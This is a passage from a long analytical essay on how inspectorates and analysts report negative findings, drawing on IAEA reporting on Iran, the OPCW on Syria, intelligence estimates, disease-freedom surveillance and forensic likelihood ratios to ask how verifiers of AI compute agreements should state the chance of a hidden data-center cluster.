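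The Security Council wrote the formula into law in 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. Its resolution, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, asked the head of the IAEA to report as soon as the agency reached the "Broader Conclusion" on Iran. Under the deal, an early report would have brought forward the end of some restrictions. Diplomats can tie a clause like that to a statement the agency either issues or doesn't, but to tie it to a probability they would first have had to agree on how small a chance of a secret programme they would accept.

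### Iran, from assurance withheld to no conclusion

Iran never received the IAEA's broader conclusion. It stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, so it could at best receive the conclusion about declared material. Since early 2025 the IAEA has used nearly every kind of negative sentence about Iran, sometimes several in the same month.

In late 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. The agency responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May. It described undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations, but reported no credible indications that Iran was still running an undeclared, structured programme of the kind it had run until the early 2000s. In June Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board that until Iran helped to settle the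 open questions, the IAEA would not "be in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

Iran has no small quantities protocol, so on the 2024 numbers it must also have been among the 31 states whose declared material the agency concluded had remained in peaceful activities. On 12 June 2025, the board found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". These statements can all be true, because the annual conclusion covered material that Iran had declared, while the board was considering everything that Iran should have declared. A minister who read only one of them would have formed a quite different impression depending on which it was.

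Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the board's finding also allowed it to report Iran to the Security Council without showing that any nuclear material had been diverted. The board separately found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. It last estimated Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, as of 13 June. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that 60 percent material. By the end of July, according to the agency's February report (IAEA, 2026), it was reminding Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of such material within a month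 and that verification was overdue.

The agency's wording hardened over the following year. In November 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes, it wrote of concerns about "possible diversion" of declared material. On 29 January 2026 it wrote to Iran that without declarations, status reports and access to verify them, it would not be able to conclude that there had been no diversion. The agency was warning Iran that it would soon have to withhold that conclusion unless Iran met these conditions. Iran replied four days later that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

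American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February. The IAEA's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), lists what the agency could not verify, including the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, and whether Iran had suspended enrichment. The agency also had "outstanding concerns" about undeclared material. In its annual statement for 2025, it drew no conclusion about the material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

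The agency drew no conclusion about enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, and the year before it drew none about 15 countries with an outdated protocol and hardly any nuclear material. It used the same formula in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only from the surrounding text, including the agency's adjectives. In September 2026, Grossi called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post, *Watchdog unable to verify Iran’s nuclear program for over a year*). In its confidential report of 13 November, the agency called it "a matter of proliferation concern", without "serious" (Liechtenstein, Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The agency also wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and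 inspectors have never seen. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

These adjectives amount to an unofficial scale of alarm with no published definitions. A reader can't tell whether the agency meant anything by omitting "serious" in November, or how much worse "increasingly concerned" is than "concerned". The agency avoids graded language in its conclusions but seems to use it in its commentary.

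### How governments read "cannot verify"

The Western governments on the board treated the agency's inability to draw a conclusion as a mark against Iran. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States repeated the agency's wording accurately, then wrote that Iran's actions raised urgent concerns about the nature of its nuclear programme. In the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), Australia expressed "grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion about key material. Iran blames the attacks and has told the agency that talks on monitoring can't proceed under the threat of more attacks. It also worries that others could misuse the information that inspectors collect.

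The words "we cannot conclude" should hardly change a reader's estimate on their own, but the reason behind them can. Suppose a government that had diverted uranium would refuse inspectors 95 percent of the time, while one with nothing to hide might ordinarily refuse 5 percent of the time. A refusal should then raise a reader's estimate that the government diverted uranium from 50 percent to 95 percent. But an innocent government might refuse 60 percent of the time if it had just lost its enrichment plants to air strikes and feared that inspections would help someone aim the next ones. In that case, a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 61 percent.

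The Western governments reply that Iran can admit inspectors when it wants to. It let them into the Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026. Ten other declared facilities also escaped the June 2025 attacks, and the agency got into none of them between late February and early June. That makes "impracticable" harder to believe, although fear of further strikes could also explain a refusal at undamaged sites. The refusal is evidence about Iran only to the extent that an innocent government in its position would have behaved differently, and no one can put an exact figure on that.

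On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, for breaching its obligations. Iran's mission called the resolution political (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By November, the four Western governments were complaining that for a year and a half the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium, and they said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of where material has been, from seals, cameras and repeated counts. Once that record breaks, inspectors who return have to find the material again and account for the gap.

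Some critics think the agency holds back too much. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that tracks nuclear programmes, complained in June that the agency still described bombed sites merely as "affected by the attacks", despite public information about the damage. The institute wanted the board to instruct the agency to report more. The complaint is partly fair, because the agency described "severe damage" at a heavy water plant that it had seen only in commercial satellite images, so it can evidently report more than a list of sites.

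### Syria's chemical declaration

For ten years, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning such weapons, refused to sign off on Syria's declaration of its chemical arsenal. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed them under OPCW supervision. Bashar al-Assad's government and Russia argued that Syria had met its obligations.

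OPCW staff compared Syria's chemical weapons declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and kept finding gaps. Syria amended the declaration several times, and after each round the OPCW reported that it still could not be considered accurate and complete. By late 2024, the OPCW team had raised 26 issues and settled seven.

Taken literally, the formula describes only Syria's declaration. It doesn't commit the OPCW to the view that Syria kept any weapons, since an honest but chaotic government could also have submitted an incomplete declaration. But readers had other evidence. In April 2017, almost three years after Syria had supposedly given up its last chemicals for making sarin, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held Assad's government responsible.

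After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW reported that it had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, several times as many as Assad's government had declared. These sites are only suspected, and some will probably turn out to be empty or irrelevant. But if inspectors had written in 2016 that their checks were complete and no weapons remained, they would now look badly mistaken.

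The OPCW's refusal deserves only limited credit for foresight. The declaration had gaps, so the wording would have been correct even if every suspected site had turned out to have no link to chemical weapons. It also gave ministers little useful information. Ten years of reports showed that the problem persisted, but the formula couldn't show whether the OPCW suspected a few forgotten barrels or a working arsenal. The counts of open and settled issues, and the descriptions of what each involved, were more useful.

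The IAEA had a separate file on Syria, about the building at al-Kibar that Israel destroyed in 2007. In 2011, after Syria had refused for about three years to let inspectors return, the agency took the unusual step of assessing that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board found Syria in non-compliance within weeks. Radio Farda reported in September 2026 that the agency had since settled its remaining questions about Syria's nuclear activities with the new government's help. So an inspectorate can use a probability word when its fixed formulas don't fit, at least to report something it thinks was there.

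### "Halted" and "not restarted"

Intelligence agencies routinely state how confident they are in a negative finding. In a 2007 estimate published by ODNI, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in the autumn of 2003, but they had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted that work by the middle of 2007.

The difference makes sense because the two judgments rest on different kinds of evidence. A halt can leave direct evidence, such as orders, disbanded teams and complaints. According to press accounts at the time, the agencies had obtained notes in which Iranian officers complained about the decision. The judgment that Iran had not restarted was a negative finding, which depended on the absence of any sign of new work over several years. A small team in an ordinary office building could have resumed design work without leaving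 such a sign.

A minister in 2007 mainly wanted to know whether Iran had a weapons programme at the time. A "no" required two judgments to be true, that Iran had halted its programme and that it had not restarted it, so it couldn't be more probable than the weaker one. If the agencies had put a 95 percent chance on the halt and a 75 percent chance on Iran not having restarted if it had halted, the chance of both would have been about 71 percent. They gave no such figures, and confidence levels don't convert into them, but the newspapers reported that Iran had stopped.

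Two qualifications got much less attention. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme. A footnote also defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared. Iran was openly continuing to enrich uranium, which is the hardest part of making a bomb.

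President George W. Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands, since he could hardly explain an attack on Iran when his own agencies thought it had no active weapons programme. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in early 2008 that with more time he would have described the programme differently. The estimate's confidence levels seem to have held up quite well. In 2015 the IAEA assessed that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, that some activities had continued afterwards, and that it had no credible indications of any after 2009. The problem was that the estimate defined the halted programme in a footnote, and most readers remembered the headline judgment without that definition.

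### "Havana syndrome"

From 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers reported sudden headaches, dizziness and strange sounds, first in Havana and then in many other places. Some suspected a foreign weapon. In March 2023, ODNI published an assessment by seven agencies, which had examined well over a thousand reports. Five of the agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence, while the other two made a weaker judgment.

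In a January 2025 update, five agencies still thought a foreign role very unlikely, but two had changed their judgments. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon to harm a small number of those who had reported symptoms. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these incidents.

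If a fixed formula had required the agencies to report only whether they had found an indication of a foreign attack, their 2023 and 2025 reports might have been identical. Because the agencies gave graded judgments, an injured officer or a senator could see which agencies had changed their views and by how much.

The graded version was also easier to argue over, because people who believed in a foreign weapon could quote the two agencies and those who didn't could quote the five. Part of the disagreement came from the scope of the negative finding. A finding that no adversary was behind the reported incidents in general is compatible with a foreign attack on three or four people, and the agencies that changed their judgments in 2025 were writing about such a small group. Averaging "very unlikely" and "roughly even chance" couldn't settle the matter, because the judgments were about slightly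 different questions. An inspector who writes that hidden data centers are very unlikely should likewise say whether that means large campuses or any unreported rack of chips.

### Fixed formulas or graded judgments

Fixed formulas are hard to manipulate. An official who wants a more favourable report on an ally can press analysts to change "unlikely" to "very unlikely", and few outsiders would notice. To get the broader conclusion for a country that hasn't earned it, the official would have to make the IAEA say it had completed a check when it hadn't, and several inspectors would know that was a lie. The case of Ukraine is some evidence that the agency follows its rule. The agency withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine even though the country was under invasion, most board members sympathised with it, and inspectors had found nothing worrying there. That makes it harder for Iran to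 argue that the agency withholds conclusions only from governments the West dislikes.

The formulas also let readers compare countries and years, as long as the standard behind them stays the same. When the standard changes, as it did for the small states in 2024, the numbers change even though nothing has changed in the countries themselves.

The main drawback of standard formulas is that they discard information. The agency publishes the same conclusion for all 63 states still under evaluation for 2025, although some may have joined recently and have almost no nuclear industry, while the agency may have specific unanswered questions about others. The sentence on Japan has been the same since 2003, regardless of whether the agency's checks there improved or got worse. The agency can't use a formula to report that the chance of a secret programme has risen from 1 percent to 6 percent, although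 a minister might want to act on that.

Graded judgments show how much uncertainty remains, but whoever issues them has to defend every step on the scale, and readers can drop the qualifications. Defending them would be harder for an inspectorate than it is for an intelligence agency, because the inspectorate would have to defend each state's figure to that state in front of the state's rivals.

The choice between a fixed formula and a probability estimate depends partly on how readers use the report. If a sanction or a reduction in inspections follows automatically, a fixed formula is better because the parties can agree in advance what triggers that response and can check whether the inspectors did the work. A minister deciding how much to spend on a second search needs to know how probable a hidden site is, and a fixed formula doesn't give that probability. The IAEA has mostly left that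 estimate to governments, which base it on their own intelligence and suspicions. Iran's case shows the drawback, because the board members all read the same "cannot verify" and each could interpret it to fit roughly what it already believed.

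## What a clean search supports

When inspectors find nothing and report this in a fixed formula, a minister still has to work out how likely it is that a hidden data center exists. The rule from the passport example applies here too, and it is easier to use in a form that separates what the search showed from what the minister already believed.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Failing to find something can be evidence that it is absent. A man who opens his fridge and sees no milk has excellent evidence that there is none, because he would almost certainly have noticed a bottle. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, used it to answer people who pointed out that nobody had found the banned weapons.

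Finding nothing is evidence of absence if a clean result is more likely when the thing is absent than when it is present. Suppose inspectors read a country's customs records and find no unexplained shipments of chips. If the chips for a hidden cluster were smuggled in, the records would look the same with or without the cluster. The clean result would then not be evidence that the cluster is absent, and reading the records for another six months would not change that.

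A spotless result can occasionally be evidence of concealment. Suppose inspectors would find no odd power bills or unexplained buildings in only 20 percent of honest large countries, but in 60 percent of countries whose governments had hidden a cluster and rehearsed the visit. A first inspection that finds neither should then triple the odds of a hidden cluster.

The calculations below set that case aside by assuming that the inspectors followed up every false alarm, such as a cold-storage warehouse that looked like a data center from above, until they had explained it. An innocent country therefore always gets a clean result.

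### One search, several answers

Suppose inspectors find nothing in a search that would detect a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents 90 percent of the time and a cluster of 10,000 only 40 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.)

A clean result is certain if there is no large cluster and has a 10 percent chance if there is one, so the likelihood ratio is 10, meaning the result is ten times as probable without the cluster. For the small cluster, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7. In general, if the detection probability is *d* and the inspectors have resolved every false alarm, the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − *d*). The name can be confusing because the intelligence agencies use "likelihood" for the probability of the event itself.

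The likelihood ratio is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it isn't so, which makes a 20 percent chance odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

odds of a hidden cluster after the search = odds before the search ÷ likelihood ratio.

A minister who put the chance of a large cluster at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, should lower the odds to 1 to 40. That is one chance in 41, or about 2.4 percent. Ministers who started from other odds should also divide them by ten. The table gives the results for three priors, with the terms Directive 203 assigns to them.

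| Chance before the search | 100,000 H100-equivalents, after | Directive 203 term | 10,000 H100-equivalents, after | Directive 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | none (below the scale) | 3% | almost no chance |
| 20% | 2.4% | almost no chance | 13% | very unlikely |
| 50% | 9% | very unlikely | 38% | unlikely |

The same search supports three different phrases, plus one probability too small for the scale. An analyst who writes "very unlikely" could be describing a suspicious minister's view of the large cluster or a moderately trusting minister's view of the small one. The search also did very little to rule out the small cluster. It lowered the trusting minister's estimate from 5 percent to 3 percent, and the suspicious minister still thought there could easily be a hidden cluster.

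Each column covers one cluster size, but a minister may want to know whether there is a hidden cluster of either size. Suppose that before the search the minister put the chance of a hidden cluster at 20 percent and thought the two sizes equally likely. Of 100 countries like this one, 80 would have no cluster, ten a large one and ten a small one. The search would come back clean in all 80 countries without a cluster, one with a large cluster and six with a small one. After a clean search, the chance that a cluster exists is therefore 7 in 87, or about 8 percent, and six times out of seven it would be a small one, which the search is poor at finding.

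### Doubt about the search itself

The 90 percent figure assumes that the search worked as the inspectors think it did. A government that had built a cluster might have learned the inspectors' methods and evaded every one, perhaps by recruiting someone on the team. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a government with a large cluster would have managed this.

A clean result in a country with a cluster can then mean either that the deception worked, which has a 10 percent chance, or that it failed and the search missed the cluster anyway, which has a 9 percent chance (0.9 × 0.1). The total is 19 percent, so the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 5.3. The minister's probability of a cluster, which started at 20 percent, ends at about 4.5 percent instead of 2.4. For the small cluster, the possibility of deception raises the final probability only from 13 percent to about 14, because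 the search was already weak.

Deception also limits what better searching can achieve. If there were a 10 percent chance that the government had fooled the searchers, even a search that never missed an undisguised cluster would have a likelihood ratio of only 10. A second search of the original quality would lower the minister's 4.5 percent to about 2.7, assuming its chance of success is independent of the first search unless the same deception defeats both. Repeating the search could never lower the figure below 2.4 percent. A new method that the government hasn't prepared for is worth more than a repeat, as with the passport behind the drawer.

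Inspectors can weaken their own search by the same amount even when no one is deceiving them. If they wrongly dismiss one real sign in ten as a false alarm, the detection probability drops from 90 to 81 percent, and the likelihood ratio is again about 5.3. The claim that they resolved every false alarm is therefore only as reassuring as the standard of proof they used.

Nobody has a record of past deceptions from which to calculate the 10 percent, so it is a guess about the most skilled cheats. Leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

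### Three things the inspectors could report

The inspectors could report the detection probability, the likelihood ratio or the posterior.

| Statement | Example | What the inspectors must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Our search would have found a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents 90 percent of the time. | How well their methods work against a hidden cluster of that size |
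| Likelihood ratio | This result is ten times more probable if there is no such cluster than if there is one. | The same, plus how often an innocent country would produce this result |
| Posterior | There is a 2.4 percent chance that such a cluster exists. | Both of these, plus how probable the cluster was before the search |

A detection probability doesn't require a prior probability that a country is cheating, so governments that distrust one another can agree on it. They can argue about how well satellites spot cooling towers without arguing about anyone's honesty. The probability applies only to a violation of a stated size and to the search that the inspectors carried out. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 analysis of ways to verify AI agreements, warns that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of even 100,000 H100-equivalents "with full confidence". The same limit applies to any search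 with a detection probability below 1.

A detection probability for one kind of search may not hold for another. The IAEA's target is about a 90 percent chance of detecting large diversions of declared nuclear material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) infers from this target that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment, but the chance of missing a secret plant could be far higher.

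Readers can also mistake a detection probability for the probability that there is no cluster. If a search with a 90 percent chance of detecting a cluster finds nothing, they may conclude there is a 90 percent chance that none exists. That is about right for a reader who initially thought a cluster was as likely as not. A hostile government that started out 80 percent sure of a cluster should still put the chance at about 29 percent, and a trusting one that started at 5 percent should be more than 99 percent sure there is none. This mistake is closely related to what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

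When the inspectors have resolved every false alarm, the likelihood ratio contains the same information as the detection probability, but it can also include other kinds of evidence. Suppose an engineer passes on a rumour of a secret site, and such rumours are twice as common in countries that have one. The inspectors can account for the rumour by halving the likelihood ratio from 10 to 5, but they can't express it as a detection probability. They can also multiply the ratio by the likelihood ratios from independent checks.

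The likelihood ratio depends partly on priors. In the example above, the ratio for "a cluster of either size" is about 2.9, which assumes that half of the clusters would be large and half small. Assuming that a cheating government would nearly always build small gives a ratio close to 1.7. The inspectors can avoid choosing between these assumptions by reporting a separate ratio for each size.

Of the three, only the posterior answers the minister's question, and only it requires the inspectors to form a judgment about the country before they search.

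### Certifying a country free of disease

Veterinary authorities have to report clean searches when a country wants to trade animals as free of cattle tuberculosis or foot-and-mouth disease. Proving that a country is free of a disease would require testing every animal with a test that never errs. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that vets instead choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate the chance that their survey would have found at least one case if the disease were present at that level. They call this detection probability the sensitivity of the surveillance.

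If vets test *n* animals at random and the test catches an infected animal with probability *s*, the survey's sensitivity at a design prevalence of *P* is 1 − (1 − *Ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a perfect test and a design prevalence of 1 percent, testing 299 animals gives a survey sensitivity of 95 percent. If the test catches only 80 percent of infected animals, vets must test about 373 to reach the same sensitivity.

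The European Union applies this standard to a fox tapeworm, *Echinococcus multilocularis*, that can cause a fatal liver disease in people. Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026), in *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*, checked the surveys of Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway. To keep the right to require treatment for dogs on entry, each had to run a survey that would detect the parasite at a prevalence of 1 percent with at least 95 percent confidence. The report found that none of them recorded a positive sample in the 12 months. That wording is careful, but elsewhere the report lists the prevalence in their foxes as simply 0.

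Vets call a standard "output-based" if it sets the confidence a survey must provide and lets each country choose its methods. The IAEA, by contrast, must complete a set of checks before it can use a formula. An AI agreement could adopt an output-based standard by requiring a 90 percent chance of finding a cluster of a given size. One country might meet it with electricity records and another with more inspections.

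*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) presents a method for calculating the posterior probability that a country is free of a disease. The method uses a tree of possible events, from infection to detection, to estimate the sensitivity of each part of a surveillance system. It then combines these estimates, allowing for overlap between the parts, to calculate the probability.

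Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied the method to the fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway, where nobody had ever found it. They assumed an even chance that each country was infected in January 2000. After each year's survey they lowered the probability of infection, and before the next survey they raised it to allow for the chance that an imported dog had brought the tapeworm in. By December 2009, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite was 99 percent.

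That figure applied to a design prevalence of 1 percent in foxes. It fell to 95 percent at a design prevalence of 0.5 percent, and to 54 percent at 0.05 percent. Sweden had learned almost nothing from the decade of surveys about whether the parasite was present at a very low level.

In February 2011, the month the study appeared, a Swedish laboratory found the parasite in a fox that a hunter had shot the previous year. According to Wahlström, Lindberg and colleagues (2012), in *Investigations and actions taken during 2011*, the authorities then tested 2,985 more foxes and found three infected, a prevalence of about 0.1 percent. The 99 percent figure referred to a prevalence of 1 percent or more, so these findings did not contradict it. But the study concluded that the three countries were probably free of the parasite, and anyone who remembered only that would have been misled. An inspectorate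 could mislead people in the same way if it announced it was 99 percent sure there was no hidden compute when it meant no cluster above 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sweden's surveys also show how little the number of inspections can matter. Between 2000 and 2009, inspectors examined about 88,000 pigs, 207,000 wild boars and fewer than 3,000 foxes, but the foxes supplied most of the evidence. Pigs rarely catch the parasite, and few inspectors would have recognised it, so each year's pig inspections had less than a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Similarly, visiting 50 buildings with large power lines could provide more evidence than visiting 5,000 others, even if the larger number would impress a minister more.

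The parasite also clusters, which violates the simple formula's assumption that every animal has the same chance of infection. For *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* (2016), Miller, Olsson and colleagues collected droppings in fields where the most likely rodent hosts lived. They found the parasite in all four regions they studied, including two whose status was unknown, but only at one to three sites in each. At one site about half the droppings were positive, while most sites had none. Hidden data centers would be even more concentrated, so inspectors who chose places at random would waste most of their visits.

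The comparison fails in two ways. First, a design prevalence makes sense for an infection because infections spread, so one that has been in a country for years should have reached some minimum level. A hidden cluster can stay at 10,000 H100-equivalents for as long as its owners like. Second, a government can adapt to the search, unlike a tapeworm. If it knew that inspectors could reliably find only clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would have a good reason to build several smaller ones.

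The method's treatment of time carries over more easily. A clean search is evidence about the country only up to the day the inspectors finished. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a government starts a large cluster, a 2.4 percent chance that it has one grows to about 4.4 percent by the following year. Another clean search with a likelihood ratio of 10 then lowers it to about 0.5 percent.

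*Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, notes that absolute proof of freedom from the disease is impossible. In 2013, EU law replaced the status of a scrapie-free country with that of a country with "a negligible risk". The new wording allows for some remaining risk but doesn't quantify it.

### Forensic reports and the prior that belongs to the court

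When a forensic scientist compares a shoe with a footprint, the result bears on guilt, but the jury has also heard about motives, alibis and witnesses. Many forensic bodies therefore want the scientist to report only how strongly the result favours one account over another. Slides published by NIST, the American standards institute, summarise the European guideline as asking scientists to assess the value of the findings and not to give an opinion on the competing propositions. The scientist supplies the likelihood ratio in the odds rule, and the court supplies the prior.

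*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scale, based on the guideline, that attaches a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. For each phrase, the table adds the detection probability a search would need for a clean result to give that much support to the claim that no hidden cluster exists.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one account over the other | Detection probability needed |
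|---|---|---|
| below 2 | no support for either | below 50% |
| 2 to 10 | weak | 50% to 90% |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | 90% to 99% |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | 99% to 99.9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong | 99.99% to 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 or more | extremely strong | 99.9999% or more |

On this scale, the search for the large cluster gives barely moderate support for its absence, and that support becomes weak once the 10 percent chance of deception is included. The search for the small cluster supports neither its presence nor its absence. Labels this cautious might surprise a minister who had heard about six months of inspections, but they are arguably more accurate than the impression given by "we found no unreported data centers."

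The labels are conventional, though. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* suggests that DNA evidence, which can produce very large likelihood ratios, influenced the scales. It found that the ratios for facial comparisons were low relative to the phrases that experts use. It also notes that on another scale, for a related statistic, a value of 30 to 100 counts as "very strong evidence". In the British regulator's guidance, "much more probable" starts at 100, while on the scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce it starts at 1,000. An inspectorate that borrowed a forensic vocabulary would have the same problem with inconsistent scales that intelligence agencies have with "highly unlikely".

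### How jurors read the evidence

Leaving the prior to the reader works only if the reader can update it correctly. Researchers test this by asking people how probable they think guilt is before and after they read a forensic result. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives what Morrison and colleagues call the effective likelihood ratio, the weight that the person gave the evidence. A juror who starts at 20 percent and hears that the evidence is ten times more probable if the defendant is guilty should end at about 71 percent. If the juror ends at 50 percent instead, the effective likelihood ratio is four.

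An earlier review by Eldridge, which Morrison and colleagues quote, concluded that jurors often undervalue forensic evidence. They don't understand numbers well, although they may prefer to hear them. They vary widely in how they interpret verbal phrases, but tend to rank them in roughly the right order.

*Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, describes how the psychologist Kristy Martire gave some mock jurors numerical statements, such as that the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made the mark, and gave others a verbal equivalent. In experiments that Martire and colleagues published in 2013, people who read that the evidence gave weak support for guilt tended to become less sure of guilt, as though it favoured the defendant. The effect was strongest with words. It did not appear when the weak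 evidence favoured the accused. A country's position after a clean search is closer to that case, so ministers may not make the same mistake.

The choice of format may matter less than these results suggest. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, reports that Bali and Martire found no significant difference between numbers, phrases and flat conclusions when people read a whole expert report. Earlier studies that did find differences mostly used snippets. Morrison and colleagues examined 17 papers and concluded that the research can't yet identify the best way to present a likelihood ratio. None of the studies tested a likelihood ratio put into words, such as "much more probable if there is no cluster than if there is one". The phrases they did test, such as "strong support", leave out the comparison.

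As a modest remedy, *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests giving readers a short table of example priors and the posterior each leads to. Readers can then find the row closest to their own view without multiplying anything. The table of three ministers above does this.

### Should verifiers ever state a posterior?

The main reason to state the probability that a hidden cluster remains is that a minister needs it to decide how much to spend on another search. Meletis and colleagues describe the calculation for disease, where the expected cost of an error is the chance of a missed infection multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would do 10 billion dollars' worth of harm. After the search with possible deception, a second search has about a 1.9 percent chance of catching a cluster that the first missed. If catching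 it would prevent all the harm, the second search is worth up to about 190 million dollars. A minister given only a detection probability would have to supply a prior to calculate that figure, and may well choose a bad one or skip that step and read "90 percent" as the probability that there is no cluster.

Vets do publish posteriors, and to avoid giving offence they assign every country the same conventional prior of 50 percent. When Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues lowered the prior probability of infection to 20 percent, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite in 2000 rose from 53 to 82 percent. That year's survey had tested only 11 foxes, so the result depended mostly on the prior. By 2009, after nine more years of surveys, changing the prior made no difference.

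An AI inspectorate with a weak search would be in Sweden's position in 2000. If it gave each of 20 member states a 50 percent prior for a cluster of 10,000 and found nothing anywhere, it would have to report a 38 percent chance of a hidden cluster in every state. It would then expect seven or eight hidden clusters in total, even though the 50 percent prior was only a convention. Realistic priors would avoid this, but they would have to differ between states, and the IAEA's uniform wording avoids an argument over those differences.

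A published posterior is also hard to combine with other evidence. Suppose the inspectors announce a 2.4 percent probability of a cluster, and a government has an informant whose report is three times as probable if there is a cluster as if there isn't. If the inspectors hadn't heard the report, the government should move to about 7 percent. If they had already raised their prior because of it, the government should stay at 2.4 percent. The government can't tell which from the posterior alone. If the inspectors publish a likelihood ratio for the search, the government can apply it to its own prior along with its own intelligence, and count each piece of evidence once.

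A posterior is also easier to manipulate. Lowering the prior from 20 to 5 percent reduces the posterior from 2.4 to 0.5 percent, about the same as keeping the prior at 20 percent and conducting a search with nearly five times the likelihood ratio. Engineers who know what satellites can see can challenge an exaggerated detection probability, but nobody can check a prior in the field.

These objections are strongest when the search is weak, because the posterior then depends mostly on the prior. They are much weaker when the search is good. With a likelihood ratio of 19, which requires a detection probability of about 95 percent after allowing for deception, a minister who started at 50 percent should end at 5 percent. All three ministers in the example would then be at or below 5 percent, and the inspectors could write "almost no chance" without taking sides. If some member governments started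 well above 50 percent, the inspectors would need a better search before they could use that phrase on everyone's behalf.

Below that level, the inspectors do better to give the detection probability for each size and let readers supply the prior. Vets already have tools for this, such as a calculator from the veterinary consultancy Ausvet that asks users how confident they were before the survey, then shows the sensitivity and the resulting confidence side by side. The inspectors can also make a statement about probability without a prior of their own, by working backwards from a threshold. After the search for the large cluster, anyone who started below about 34 percent should now put the chance under 5 percent. With the chance of deception, that starting point drops to about 22 percent, and for the small cluster it is only 8 percent. A minister who thought there was a 10 percent chance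 of a hidden cluster of 10,000 should therefore still put it above 5 percent after the search.

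## Published estimates of hidden AI compute

Nobody has inspected a country for undeclared AI compute, so a minister has no measured figures to replace the invented ones above. Several research groups have estimated how much compute could go missing, how much already has, and how easily someone could find it. They use different units, assumptions and words for uncertainty, so it isn't obvious whether their estimates agree.

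### Chips without a known owner

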